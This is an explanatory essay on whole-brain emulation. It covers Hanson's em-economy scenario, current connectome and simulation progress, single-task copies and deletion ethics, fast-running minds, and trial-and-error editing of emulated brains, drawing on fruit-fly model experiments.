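# Editing emulated minds for productivity, and when they stop being human

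## Emulated workers and the reasons to change them

A whole-brain emulation would be a computer model of one particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person did. Nobody has made one. Most current work towards it has scientific or medical aims, but emulation could also matter economically, because an employer could copy a worker who runs on a computer. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a future in which such copies, which he calls "ems", do almost all the work that people do now, for wages not far above the cost of running the computers. These workers would have strong reasons to become more productive, and some ways of doing so would involve altering their own minds far more than a living person can.

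### What an emulation would be

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation only if it produces them through the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might closely imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make up a plausible answer. An emulation would contain the memory trace, or could report that there was none. An employer who wants a particular engineer's judgement on a problem she never wrote about would need an emulation of her.

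Hanson argues that engineers could emulate a brain without knowing how it works as a whole. In Scientific American's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he compares the task to moving an old program onto a new computer. A programmer can study the old program and try to rewrite it, or can make the new computer behave like the old one and run the program unchanged, without understanding it. For brains, the second route needs cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a model of how each kind of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. The scan shows which cells a person has and how they connect, and the computer runs the models of those cells together.

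Laboratories already do each of these steps on a small scale. Researchers record the activity of neurons in a living animal, then fix its brain chemically, cut it into very thin sections, image the sections and trace every neuron through them. Modellers then adjust the cell models until the simulated activity matches the recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be feasible, so a human emulation would have to infer how cells behave from their structure and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do. The mapping also destroys the brain, so Hanson expects the first people to become emulations to give up their biological brains.

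### How far the work has got

Complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, exist for a roundworm with about 300 neurons and for the fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000. Models built on the fly's connectome reproduce circuit activity behind feeding and grooming. For the mouse, the largest dense reconstruction is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex containing about 120,000 of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. Researchers had checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells by hand when they released it.

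Computing at the scale of a human brain is further along than collecting data at that scale. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes how a group at Fudan University in China simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on some 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation covered about five minutes of biological time and ran at about 1/120 of natural speed. The group had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, which cannot show individual cells, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the connections it should have. The simulation showed that a computer can run a network of that size, but it was not a copy of any particular person's brain.

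Tracing cost about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome and roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Mouse neurons are larger and branch more, and Schons estimates that checking alone costs about $1,000 each. He calculates that a billion-dollar human connectome would require a price of one cent per neuron, a ten-thousandth of the zebrafish figure. He guesses that emulating a brain with under a million neurons would cost about $100 million and, if that succeeds, that a first convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion in the 2030s and a human one tens of billions by the late 2040s. He calls these numbers optimistic, since costs could easily be ten times higher and the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. He also estimates that the first human wiring diagram alone would cost about $100 billion at today's prices for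 microscopes and storage, which makes his figure for a human emulation look low. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, also wrote in May 2026 that human emulation was probably a few decades away, but this is hardly an independent estimate, since one of its scientists co-wrote the report.

Schons expects researchers to pool data from many brains, so the first human emulations would be generic rather than copies of particular people. He treats transferring one person's memories and personality as a further and more speculative step. The hardware estimates by Zanichelli and colleagues leave out lasting changes in the connections between neurons, so they describe emulations that could not form new memories. Most models also omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling (by dopamine or serotonin, for instance) that changes how whole groups of neurons respond. Hanson, by contrast,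 writes about emulations of particular people who learn on the job and have moods.

### Why wages fall, and why small gains matter

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if people learned to copy their minds into computers before anyone built human-level artificial intelligence. He argued that fast, cheap replication might make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force again. Most of the resulting minds would value life even when it was hard or short. They would multiply quickly, and wages would fall while total wealth rose.

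Wages fall because emulations are cheap to copy. Suppose the hardware for an hour of an emulation's work rents for one dollar, and some job pays ten dollars an hour. Anyone who controls a trained emulation can put another copy into that job and gain nine dollars an hour. A copy needs no childhood or schooling, so people keep making copies as long as the gap lasts, and the copies compete for the same work until the wage falls close to a dollar. Human wages are partly protected from this because raising another worker takes about twenty years.

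Now suppose that two emulations compete for that job once the wage has fallen to the cost of computing, a dollar an hour. One produces 100 units of work an hour and the other produces 105. Competition among copies of the better worker drives the price down to a dollar for 105 units, so the weaker one earns a little over 95 cents an hour, and whoever runs it loses money on every copy. A human worker who is 5% less productive might earn 5% less and keep working, but here copies of the stronger emulation fill every post.

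The same calculation applies to costs. If an engineer finds a way to run the weaker mind on 6% less computing with no loss of output, it becomes the cheaper of the two and takes the job back. Employers choose by output per unit of computing, so any part of a mind that uses computing without adding to output is an expense that a competitor could cut.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects almost all wages to lie within a factor of about four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time emulations of 1,000 people compete for jobs and 1,000 useful small changes to the model ("tweaks") are available. Most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original person. These workers need not go hungry or feel pain, and their virtual surroundings could be beautiful, but they might work 12 hours of every day as they experience it. Hanson added four sections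 to the book in a 2018 revision and was still presenting the scenario in a recorded talk, *The Age of EM* (Hanson, 2026).

Hanson assumed that emulations would arrive when other kinds of artificial intelligence were less than halfway to human ability. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. He writes that the "velocity of AI development" has made him less certain that emulated brains could help to align advanced AI with human values. His doubt fits better with human-level AI arriving before emulations.

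The wage argument also assumes competitive markets with little regulation, as Hanson acknowledges. He grants that strong global coordination to restrict copying could keep wages up, but thinks the surveillance it requires would be hard to manage. His factor of four also leaves room for some unproductive habits. If a typical job creates a few times the value of the hardware, a mind can keep such habits and still cover its costs, so a 5% advantage is more likely to decide which mind gets a job than which minds exist. The argument also requires far cheaper hardware. Schons estimates that a human model made of the simplest possible neurons would occupy about 20,000 of today's graphics processors. At that price, running an emulation would cost much more than employing the person it copied.

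### Selection, running conditions and edits

An employer who wants more output from the same amount of computing can change which minds it runs, how it runs them, or what the minds contain.

Selection means choosing which people or which copies to multiply, without changing any of them. A firm that needs tax auditors might have emulations of fifty experienced ones, try them all on the same accounts, and run 10,000 copies of the woman who makes the fewest mistakes. Each copy starts out identical to her and diverges from the others only as it has its own experiences. Hanson thinks that competition would select for people who are clever, conscientious, persistent, emotionally steady and at their best in the morning, and that the average emulation would be about as exceptional as an Olympic gold medallist or a head of state is now.

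Running conditions cover how many copies run, at what speed, for how long and from what starting point. Suppose the auditor sleeps well on Sunday, and on Monday morning her employer stores a snapshot of her, called a saved state, which can be started as often as the employer likes. When Monday's copy is tired, the employer can replace it with a fresh start from the snapshot, which is a reset. The employer can also run her at 1,000 times human speed, so that she lives through 1,000 subjective days in one calendar day. Neither practice alters the model of her brain, but her life still changes, since under daily resets she begins every day from the same Monday morning.

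An edit changes the model itself. The employer might have engineers make certain model cells respond a few per cent less to the signals that build up over a long day, so that the auditor can still concentrate in her eleventh hour of work. Her thoughts then come from a brain that differs from the one that was scanned. Hanson expects edits to stay modest, because brains are complex and engineers would still understand them poorly. He believes emulations "cannot be usefully reorganized, beyond a limited set of tweaks".

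These methods combine easily. A firm could make a different small edit to each of fifty copies and then multiply the one that works best. There is also reason to expect edits even if most early gains come from selection. Copying is exact, so the members of a clan differ only in what has happened to them since they were copied. Once firms have found the best thousand people and the best way of training each one, they have little left to select among unless somebody scans new people or alters a model. A firm would still lose business to any rival with a mind that was 5% better, and edits would be one of the few remaining ways to gain that 5%.

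### The two questions

The cases that follow raise two questions. The first is which of these changes turn a human being into another kind of being. Few people would say that the auditor stops being human because she starts work well rested. The answer is much less obvious for a mind that cannot grieve, or one that would gladly delete itself for the good of its group. The second question is who has the right to decide. The candidates include the edited emulation, its unedited copies, the employer who pays for the hardware, a court, and biological humans. If scanning destroys the brain, the original person will often not be there to ask.

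Whether edited ems are still human affects more than the standing of one worker. Hanson presents ems as the descendants of people alive now, no stranger than we would appear to our own ancestors, while biological humans live comfortably on the margins of the em economy. If ems are human, humanity has survived in his scenario and grown enormously. If their edits have made them something else, all that survives of humanity is a retired minority living beside the civilisation that replaced it. On Econlib, Bryan Caplan, another economist, asked (2016) why mere simulations would be conscious at all, and complained that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind". If Caplan's doubt is right, even a perfect, unedited copy would not continue anyone's life, and editing it would make no difference to whether humanity survives. If he is wrong, the concentration of work in a few clans makes edits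 matter more. A change that one leading clan adopts for its saved states passes to every copy started from them, so a few hundred such decisions could determine what most minds in the economy are like.

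## Copies made for one task, and minds run a thousand times faster

An employer who copies the tax auditor for a single task, or runs her much faster than a living brain, does not change the brain recorded in her scan. But either practice gives her a life that no living person has led.

### How a task copy saves money

Hanson calls a copy made for one short task a "spur". Suppose the employer starts a copy from the auditor's rested state, saved at nine in the morning, and gives the copy a set of accounts. The copy works for about an hour and writes up her findings. The employer then ends her and uses the same hardware to start another copy, who also believes it is nine o'clock and she has not begun work. Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work in an em economy, many of them on tasks that last a subjective hour.

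The hour comes from research on fatigue. In a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex, Hanson reports that people lose about 0.1% of their mental performance for each minute they work and recover about 1% for each minute they rest. After an hour the auditor is 6% below her best and needs about six minutes to recover, so breaks take up roughly a tenth of her working day. A spur who stops after an hour needs neither the break nor a night's sleep.

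Hanson puts the saving at a factor of two or three. A rough calculation (not his) gives similar numbers. An ordinary emulation uses computing for all 24 hours of her subjective day. If she works for 12 of them and loses a tenth of that time to breaks, she does 10.8 hours of work. A chain of spurs on the same hardware works all 24 hours, about 2.2 times as much. If she also takes two days off in every seven, that factor is multiplied by 7/5, to about 3.1.

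This leaves out the time each copy needs to learn her task. If every spur spends 20 minutes of her hour reading the client's file, the chain does only 16 useful hours a day, and its output falls from 2.2 to about 1.5 times that of an ordinary emulation, who reads the file once. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests taking a new snapshot once a copy has read the file and starting later copies from there. He thinks that copying a mind at its peak might multiply output "severalfold" on tasks that take less than an hour. Part of that gain comes from choosing the right moment to save. Hanson thinks emulations could afford an archive copy every five subjective minutes, so a 12-hour working day would give the employer 144 snapshots to try out.

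Alexander describes an emulated surgeon who performs five operations a day and needs to remember nothing about them the next day. Her hospital gives her one full night of sleep and saves a copy of her rested mind. When she starts to tire, she finishes the current operation, the hospital deletes her, and a rested copy does the next one. An employer could also send a worker on one holiday and start every copy from the morning after it. In another of Alexander's cases, a "trunk" emulation is on holiday every day. Each morning the employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. About 99.9% of these emulations are at work at any moment, yet all of them remember a life of constant holiday.

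Alexander's 24-hour shift is too long, though. If fatigue kept building at Hanson's rate, a copy who took no breaks would lose half her performance in a little over eight hours, so the employer would do better to replace her much sooner. Alexander also suggests running an emulation a thousand times faster during its week off, so that it misses only about ten minutes of work. This saves calendar time but no money, because Hanson expects the cost of running a mind to rise in proportion to its speed.

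Spurs could also do work that no living person can do. A company could open all its books to a spur of the auditor, who reports only whether she found anything illegal and then ends, so she can't reveal anything else she read. Hanson describes police and counsellors working this way. He also describes a "safe" that holds spurs of two people who disagree. One spur shows the other a secret, and the safe releases a single bit of information that tells the second person whether she would agree if she knew the secret.

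What a spur learns is lost when she ends, except for what she writes down. She might learn to spot a new kind of fraud, for example, but that skill is hard to put in writing. An employer would therefore still need some copies who work for weeks and years and supply the next generation of saved states.

### Is ending a copy like forgetting a party?

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson imagined an emulation who can make a copy for a venture that might pay off hugely but will more likely fail. If it fails, the copy runs out of money and loses its hardware. He thought many people would decline because they dislike the idea of such a "death". Others might think it little worse than getting too drunk at a party to remember it, because "they" would lose only their experiences since the copying. He expected evolution to favour the second attitude. In *The Age of Em* he extends the comparison to spurs,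 copies made for one short task, and says most ems would regard a spur that ends as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember.

This is a fairly safe prediction about attitudes. Alexander points out that some emulations will think this way, that they will be the ones who volunteer for short tasks, and that the others will lose out economically. Richard Ngo, in Thinking Complete's *My attitude towards death* (2022), adds that people probably care about being one particular continuing self because they evolved where nobody could be duplicated. He can easily imagine that if evolution continued in a world with copies, concern for one's own survival would give way to concern for the survival of a copy. But employers would multiply minds with this attitude whether or not it is correct, so an em's calm about deletion would be an accident of the labour market, just as Ngo's point suggests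 that human horror at deletion is an accident of evolution.

The argument that the calm is justified comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* he held that what matters in survival is a psychological relation, not identity as such. Shulman quotes his definitions of connectedness and continuity. Two stages of a life are connected when direct links join them, such as a memory of an earlier experience. They are continuous when overlapping chains of strong connectedness join them, so a woman of eighty may remember nothing of being five and still be continuous with the child.

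Suppose the auditor agrees to the copying at nine o'clock. By ten, two people remember her childhood, love her husband and intend to finish her training course, and one of them has also spent an hour on a client's accounts. The employer ends that one. Everything she cared about at nine continues in the other copy, and only an hour's memories are gone. By this argument, if survival consists in those links, she has survived, and has lost about as much as she would by forgetting an evening.

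Holden Karnofsky defends a version of this view in *What counts as death?* He thinks each person stops existing from moment to moment and is replaced by a successor, and he cares about his own successors much as he cares about a friend. For him, death in the ordinary sense is bad because it cuts off his projects and relationships, so he would not mind being destroyed and replaced by a copy elsewhere. He presents this as how things feel to him, and he grants that someone could share his view of the self and still care a great deal, for its own sake, whether future selves get to exist. That person would have a reason to object to ending the spur.

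In Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Ronald Bailey quotes Hanson's remark that deleting a copy made a few hours ago "could usually be seen as a rather small loss". Bailey objects that each of these copies, or spurs, would be a fully aware mind with its own identity. He expects conflict over ending them, although they would have little time to organise a revolt. In the newsletter Exolymph (2016), the writer imagines ten conscious copies of herself and argues that killing five of them would be wrong even though they are identical.

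These objections concern the spur's position at ten o'clock, when she is facing her end. She may have decided at 9:40 to phone her sister that evening, and nobody will remember the decision. A defender of Hanson can reply that a drunk guest at midnight is in the same position. The woman who wakes up the next morning shares all the guest's memories up to eight o'clock and none from later, and the surviving auditor has the same relation to the spur. The two cases match on a purely psychological view, and differ only for someone who thinks it matters that the guest's own brain wakes up while the spur's process stops.

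Philosophers are almost evenly divided on a closely related question, whether a person survives a teleporter that destroys her body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, slightly more than a third said, or leaned towards saying, that she survives, and slightly fewer said that she dies. Shulman notes that this case concerns a person and her successor. A spur and the auditor who outlives her are more like siblings, so even a philosopher who would step into the teleporter might be unwilling to end a spur.

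Sedation is a closer parallel than the party. Some sedatives leave patients awake and talking during a procedure they later don't remember. Most people would accept such a drug calmly, which supports Hanson. But if a patient cried out in pain, a doctor who carried on because she would forget it would still be hurting her. Similarly, the auditor can reasonably regard the arrangement as a small loss at nine o'clock, but that does not settle what her employer owes a spur who says at ten o'clock that she wants to go on living. The employer who overrides that wish is acting against a person who minds. How much the spur loses also depends on how long she has run. After an hour, her life contains little that the other copy's lacks, but after a year it might include a marriage.

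Instead of deleting a spur, an employer could retire her at a very slow speed, an option Hanson mentions. This costs little per spur, but the costs add up. A post filled by hour-long spurs produces 24 of them a day. If each one then runs at a thousandth of human speed, each day's retirees add 2.4% to the cost of the post, and after six weeks the retirees cost as much to run as the post itself. Each would experience less than nine hours per calendar year. Storing a spur without running her would cost much less, but she gains nothing from it unless somebody starts her again.

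Employers would more likely avoid the problem by choosing minds that rarely object. Since every copy from one saved state begins the same, a firm can run a hundred of them, ask each at the end of the hour whether she objects to being deleted, and keep only a state whose copies almost never do. (Copies who accept deletion out of loyalty to a group have a different motive.) This selection would make protests rare, but their absence would then be weak evidence that deleting spurs is harmless, because the employer picked the minds for their answers.

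### A thousand subjective days in one calendar day

Hanson expects working emulations to typically run at 1,000 times human speed. At that speed, a calendar day lasts 2.7 subjective years, so Bailey's "more than three" is slightly too high. An emulation would wait 83 subjective minutes for a biological human to finish a five-second sentence, and 17 minutes for a computer program that takes one second to answer.

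Distances also feel longer at this speed. A signal takes 0.1 milliseconds to travel 15 kilometres and back at the speed of light, which feels like 0.1 seconds to an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed. That is about the longest delay people don't notice in conversation, so Hanson sets 15 kilometres as the limit for such emulations to meet comfortably in virtual reality. A round trip between London and New York would take at least 37 subjective seconds. Alexander reckons that a one-hour hypersonic flight from New York to Los Angeles would feel like forty days. Emulations who wanted physical bodies would need tiny ones to keep up with their thoughts. For a mind running at 260 times human speed, Hanson's 1994 essay describes a body 7 millimetres tall that uses 16 watts and glows "like Tinkerbell". At 1,000 times, the body would be about a millimetre tall.

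If cost rises in proportion to speed, the fast auditor costs 1,000 times as much per calendar hour and does 1,000 times as much work, so each task costs the same. Employers would pay for speed when they need an answer soon or when one person has to keep track of many others, so Hanson expects managers and programmers to run fast. He also expects the economy to double every few weeks and jobs to change with it. If it doubled once a month, a forty-year career at human speed would span 480 doublings, and the auditor's training would be useless almost immediately. At 1,000 times human speed, the whole career would take about 15 days.

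Existing hardware is far too slow to emulate a mind at 1,000 times human speed. The Fudan group's simulation would have to run 120,000 times faster than it did to reach that speed. The first emulations may well think more slowly than the people they copy.

If emulations do reach these speeds, the difference would separate them from living people more thoroughly than any distance on Earth. Suppose the auditor's husband is still biological. A week after her scan, she would have lived 19 years without him. She could move to slower hardware and spend an hour with him at human speed, but her colleagues would live through six weeks in that hour. Each time she met her old family, she would lose much of her place in the new world. Hanson thinks ems would feel gratitude towards humans but little respect.

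Emulations running at different speeds would also lose touch with each other. Alexander imagines a couple in which the man's new job requires 10,000 times human speed, while the nightclub where the woman sings will pay for only 100. A sentence she says in five seconds now takes more than eight minutes of his time. She lets him keep her source code, and when he is lonely he pays to run a fast copy of her. Alexander calls this a happy ending, but the copy starts to diverge from the original at once, and within a few evenings the man is close to someone whose recent life the original knows nothing about.

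Hanson expects speeds to settle into clusters, each about eight times faster than the one below. An em listening to someone one cluster below would take 40 seconds to hear a five-second sentence, which is tedious but possible. If the speaker were two clusters below, it would take more than five minutes. The clusters would socialise separately, perhaps in different districts of a city. Since faster ems would have many marks of higher status, he thinks the clusters would become classes. He suggests weighting votes by speed, because counting one vote per em works badly. A biological human would then presumably have a thousandth of a typical em's vote.

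In this class system, unlike most, anybody who can pay for the hardware can move up instantly, and copies of the same person could live in every class. People can also visit a lower class, but doing so sets back their careers, and people at the top of a hierarchy don't often accept such setbacks.

### Minds that are several centuries old

A mind running at 1,000 times human speed lives three subjective centuries in less than four months. Hanson thinks emulations would have to retire at about that age, because brains, like other complex systems that adapt to their surroundings, become less flexible as they gain experience, and older emulations could no longer compete with younger ones. In 1994 he was less sure what form this decline would take. He wrote that after a few hundred or thousand years emulations might "go crazy in some now unknown way", or might merely find it harder to learn.

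There is no direct evidence for this, since nobody has lived past about 120. Old people learn new skills more slowly, but it is hard to tell how much of this comes from biological ageing and how much from accumulated experience. An emulation might not age biologically, in which case Hanson's limit would depend on experience alone. The limit also assumes that the emulation can form new memories, since one that could not would not become less flexible over time.

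Clans could get round the limit by returning to saved states from before the decline. A firm might save the auditor at a subjective age of 50, near the peak that Hanson expects for most jobs, and start new copies from that state for as long as her skills remained useful. Each long-lived copy would still grow old, find that younger versions of herself had taken her work, and have to live on savings or stop. Alexander shows that she would need little money to keep running slowly. If a year at normal speed costs $100, then $10 invested at 1% pays for running at a thousandth of that speed indefinitely. She would experience about a week every twenty calendar years. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two before something replaces it, so she might experience less than a day of it.

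### Whether this is still a human life

Hanson argues that emulations' lives would still be human, given how much human life has already changed. Farmers' lives would have appalled foragers, and office workers' lives would have appalled farmers, yet nobody concludes that either group stopped being human. He asks readers to see the em world as its inhabitants would. Emulations running at the same speed would notice nothing odd about their own pace. They would meet in virtual offices and bars, make friends, marry, swear and go to church. Whole teams could be copied and retired together, so a spur, a copy made for one task, need not work among strangers. A spur copied from an auditor would have fifty years of memories, including a real childhood, and would feel as the auditor does on any good morning.

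The case against is that being human involves a certain kind of life as well as a certain kind of brain. People grow up, form attachments over decades, often raise children, and expect a tomorrow. A spur remembers such a life but will not continue it. Hanson himself expects em children to be rare, and he suggests that shared virtual spaces would hide spurs unless somebody asked to see them. Alexander accepts that ems chosen for their love of work could be happy working all day, but he still objects. He writes that *Brave New World* also had plentiful food and full employment, and that people have values beyond comfort and security that they may want to defend even if those values are arbitrary. He places ems with and without leisure on a scale that runs from human society to an economy with nobody in it who wants anything for its own sake.

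Hanson's historical comparison is weaker for spurs than for fast emulations. Farmers and office workers kept the same life cycle as foragers, and most of what they did on one day affected what they did on the next. A fast emulation keeps that continuity. She has lost her family and the sun, as some emigrants and submarine crews do for a time, but she has years ahead and people to share them with. A spur has no later life for her hour of work to affect. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that many moral intuitions depend on assumptions about human nature that need not hold for digital minds. One such assumption is that anyone who remembers a life will also live more of it.

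A mind can lead an inhuman life and still be human. A child who grows up locked in a cellar has missed most of what makes a human life, and we call this a terrible wrong because the child is a human being. An auditor's spur, a copy made to do an hour of bookkeeping, starts with the same brain as the auditor who went to bed the night before. If the auditor is human, it is hard to see how that hour of work could change this. Someone who finds the spur's life inhuman can object to how her employer treats her, but has no grounds for denying that she is a person.

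The old and fast emulation is harder to classify. Nobody edits her, but her brain keeps changing as she learns, and after three centuries most of her memories and habits would come from a world that no biological human has seen. Parfit's chains of connectedness would still link her to the woman who was scanned, although she might remember almost nothing of that woman's life. She could end up less like any living person than a copy with one small edit made yesterday.

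## Editing a brain emulation that nobody understands

The model of the auditor's brain would be an enormous list of numbers, such as how strongly each cell excites the next and how quickly it recovers after firing. An engineer could change any of these numbers in a moment. Knowing which ones to change is much harder, because engineers can scan and copy a brain without understanding how it works.

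### Why a working emulation could be opaque

Engineers could build an emulation from models of single cells, so they might finish it without knowing which cells make the auditor suspicious of an invoice for a round sum. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list exchange with Rafal Smigrodzki, Hanson (2016) compared the problem to having dozens of old financial programs only as object code, the instructions that the machine runs, without the readable source code. You could run all of them, but it would be very difficult to work out a general design for financial software from them. Hanson thinks the brain is the same kind of tangle.

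Unlike a brain surgeon, an engineer editing an emulation can read the state of every cell, stop the model at any moment and go back to an earlier version after a mistake. But she can't tell from these data what a change will do to an emulated auditor's judgement, so she has to make the change and observe the result.

Some of the numbers may also be wrong. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that recordings of a brain's ordinary activity often don't determine a model's settings. Two versions of the auditor could therefore behave alike but respond differently to the same edit. An employer might not mind, as long as the version he runs does good work, but he couldn't assume that a change modelled on a drug would affect her as the drug affects patients.

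### Kinds of edit

The simplest way to change a mind without knowing how it works is to alter a global setting, as many drugs do. For example, an engineer could imitate a drug that keeps dopamine active for longer by increasing a number wherever the model calculates dopamine's effects. In his review on Slate Star Codex, Alexander points out that the software version could be much stronger than the pill, because an emulation has no body to suffer side effects. An engineer could also apply the change to only one small region of the brain. These edits require a model that includes chemical signals like dopamine, which most current models omit.

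An engineer could also silence a region by blocking the signals that leave it, or stimulate it by feeding in extra ones. These edits correspond to surgery and implanted electrodes, except that she could undo them completely by loading a saved state. Shulman lists drugs, neurosurgery and genetic changes among the interventions that software could imitate.

Hanson adds that ems may expand or reduce particular brain regions. Shrinking a region could be worthwhile even if it didn't improve the auditor's work, because a smaller brain costs less to run. Enlarging one looks harder, because a scan shows how existing cells connect but not how to connect new ones. Engineers would probably have to duplicate existing cells and hope the emulation learned to use them.

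Automated search needs the least insight of all. A program changes many settings at once, scores the result and keeps whatever scores better.

### Copy, change, test, delete

Shulman describes how a firm could run such a search on people. The firm makes many copies of one emulation, changes them in different ways and measures how well they work. It uses the best performers as the template for the next generation and deletes the rest, which frees the hardware for another round. He expects most changes to leave the copies cognitively impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make them more productive. A firm could not afford the search if it had to keep every failed copy running.

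Alexander thinks this would speed up brain research enormously. Researchers can't easily open a living person's brain to experiment on it, and the government would object. With emulations, they could run randomised trials on thousands of copies and reload any that died. Hanson noted in 1994 that experimenters could rerun a trial from an identical starting point. In an ordinary drug trial, researchers need many patients to average out the differences between people who take the drug and people who take the placebo. Copies of the auditor from one saved state would have no such differences to average out.

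The copies' results would still vary, because some accounts are harder to audit than others. Giving every copy the same accounts would not solve this. Unless the model includes random noise, a mind that starts from the same state and receives the same inputs will do the same thing each time, so repeating the test adds no information. An edit that helps with those accounts might also fail on others. The firm therefore has to vary the work and average the results, although averages can mislead.

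### The best of 10,000 useless edits

Neither Shulman nor Alexander puts numbers on such a trial, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the auditor's output varies by about 10% from hour to hour and an hour of computing costs a dollar. A firm tries 10,000 edits, runs 100 copies of each for an hour, and compares each edit's average output with her unedited average, which is already well measured. Averaging 100 results reduces the standard error of each measured gain to 1%.

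If none of the edits does anything, about 230 of them will still appear by chance to raise output by more than 2%, and about 13 by more than 3%. The best will appear to raise it by nearly 4% on average. This apparent gain grows with the number of edits tested. The best of 100 would appear to add 2.5%, and the best of a million 4.9%. If the firm adopted the best edit and repeated the process ten times, it would believe that it had raised output by almost half, although the auditor's productivity had not changed.

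The remedy is to test the winners again on fresh copies and new accounts. A useless edit that by luck appeared to add 4% in the first round will on average appear to add nothing in the second. The firm could run 10,000 copies of each of the best 100 edits, which would cost a million dollars, as the first round did, and cut the standard error to 0.1%. The best of 100 useless edits would then appear to add only a quarter of 1%.

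Retesting also finds the edits that work. If ten of the original 10,000 really raised output by 2%, about four of them would reach the top 100, and they would score far higher than the rest in the second round. A clan with a million working copies would then save $20,000 an hour from any one of these edits and recover the two million dollars in 100 hours. A clan with a thousand copies would need 100,000 hours. Shulman notes that some edits may work only on the mind the firm developed them for. In that case a small clan couldn't simply use a large clan's results, and the largest clans would gain an even greater advantage.

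Fresh copies protect the firm against lucky scores, but they all take the same kind of test. An edit that made the auditor slightly worse at noticing when a colleague was upset would pass every test of her bookkeeping. If each adopted edit weakened this ability by half a per cent, she would lose 39% of it after 100 edits without any score falling. Tests that last an hour also can't detect a depression that takes a month to develop. Some damage might even improve the score, since an auditor who no longer cares whether a client loses his house may finish sooner.

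A firm could guard against this by saving an unedited copy of the auditor and running both versions through the same month. That takes 720 times as long as an hour's test, and it reveals only the differences that someone thinks to look for. Competition would discourage such care. Shulman argues that rivals could be forced to adopt an edit that raised productivity, even if it also raised the risk of insanity or changed values.

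### What experiments on brain models have found

The nearest thing to this kind of editing so far is work on a fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons of the fly's central brain, with some 50 million connections between them. Every neuron in the model follows the same "leaky integrate-and-fire" rule:

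dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / T

Here v is the cell's voltage, v₀ is its resting level of −52 millivolts, g is the input still acting on it from other cells, and T is 20 milliseconds. Without input, the voltage drifts back to rest. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the cell fires and returns to the resting level. Each firing changes g in the next cell by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between them, up or down depending on the chemical the sending cell probably uses. The 0.275 was the only number the team had to choose freely. The others came from earlier studies and the wiring diagram, and the team did not train the model on any behaviour.

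The team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. With the real wiring, the motor neuron fired in every simulation. When the team shuffled the connection strengths, the motor neuron fired in only one simulation out of 100, so the model's success depended on the fly's particular wiring. The team then silenced the 200 most responsive neurons one at a time, and also stimulated each one. It found 47 neurons that could drive the motor neuron, 14 of which were also necessary for its normal response to sugar. Silencing a neuron mattered most when the sugar signal was weak, because a strong signal could reach the motor neuron by other routes. An edit to a human emulation could similarly look harmless in an easy test and fail in a harder one.

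Shiu and colleagues tested many of these predictions in living flies, using light to switch particular neurons on or off. They activated 106 types of cell. The model had predicted that 11 would make the fly extend its proboscis, and ten did, as did four of the 95 that it had predicted would not. Silencing neurons is closer to what an editor would do. Of six neurons that the model predicted were necessary for the response to water, five were, and of five that it predicted were unnecessary, four were. Overall, 91% of 164 predictions held. The experiment with 106 cell types inflates that figure, because guessing "no movement" for all of them would have been right 87% of the time. Without that experiment, the figure is 84%, which is still impressive for so simple a model.

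The wiring diagram alone would have given some wrong answers. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Only the larger input made that neuron fire strongly, in both the model and real flies. The team traced the difference to three inhibitory cells but had not yet tested this explanation in a living fly.

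The model's failures matter more for editing. It starts with every neuron silent, so switching on an inhibitory cell has no effect unless something else is already active. It also omits hunger and other internal states, and the slower chemical signals that adjust whole circuits. One neuron that the model wrongly predicted to be unimportant for feeding on sugar appears to depend on such signals. Changes to mood and motivation would act largely through these missing signals. The human brain has about 675,000 times as many neurons as the model, and a feeding reflex is much simpler than an auditor's judgement.

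Other researchers have replaced trial and error with calculation. In gradient descent, the method that trains most artificial neural networks, a program works out how a small change to each setting would affect the error, then adjusts all the settings together and repeats. Most older brain simulators did not allow this calculation. *A differentiable brain simulator bridging brain simulation and brain-inspired computing* (2023) introduced one that did, called BrainPy. In *Jaxley*, Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to detailed cell models that include each neuron's branches and the channels in its membrane.

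One network that Deistler and colleagues simulated had 2,000 neurons with detailed branches, a million synapses and 3.2 million adjustable settings. Simulating a fifth of a second took 21 seconds on one graphics processor. Testing the settings one by one would have taken more than two years, while the gradient calculation covered all of them in 144 seconds. With simpler cell shapes, the method could handle many millions of synapses on one processor. Deistler and colleagues also compared gradient descent with a genetic algorithm, which tries many variants and breeds from the best, much like Shulman's loop. On a model of one cell with 19 settings, gradient descent needed almost ten times fewer simulations. On recordings from four real cells, the two methods did about equally well. With 1,390 settings, the genetic algorithm's error after 500 rounds was about 100 times higher than gradient descent's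 within 100 rounds.

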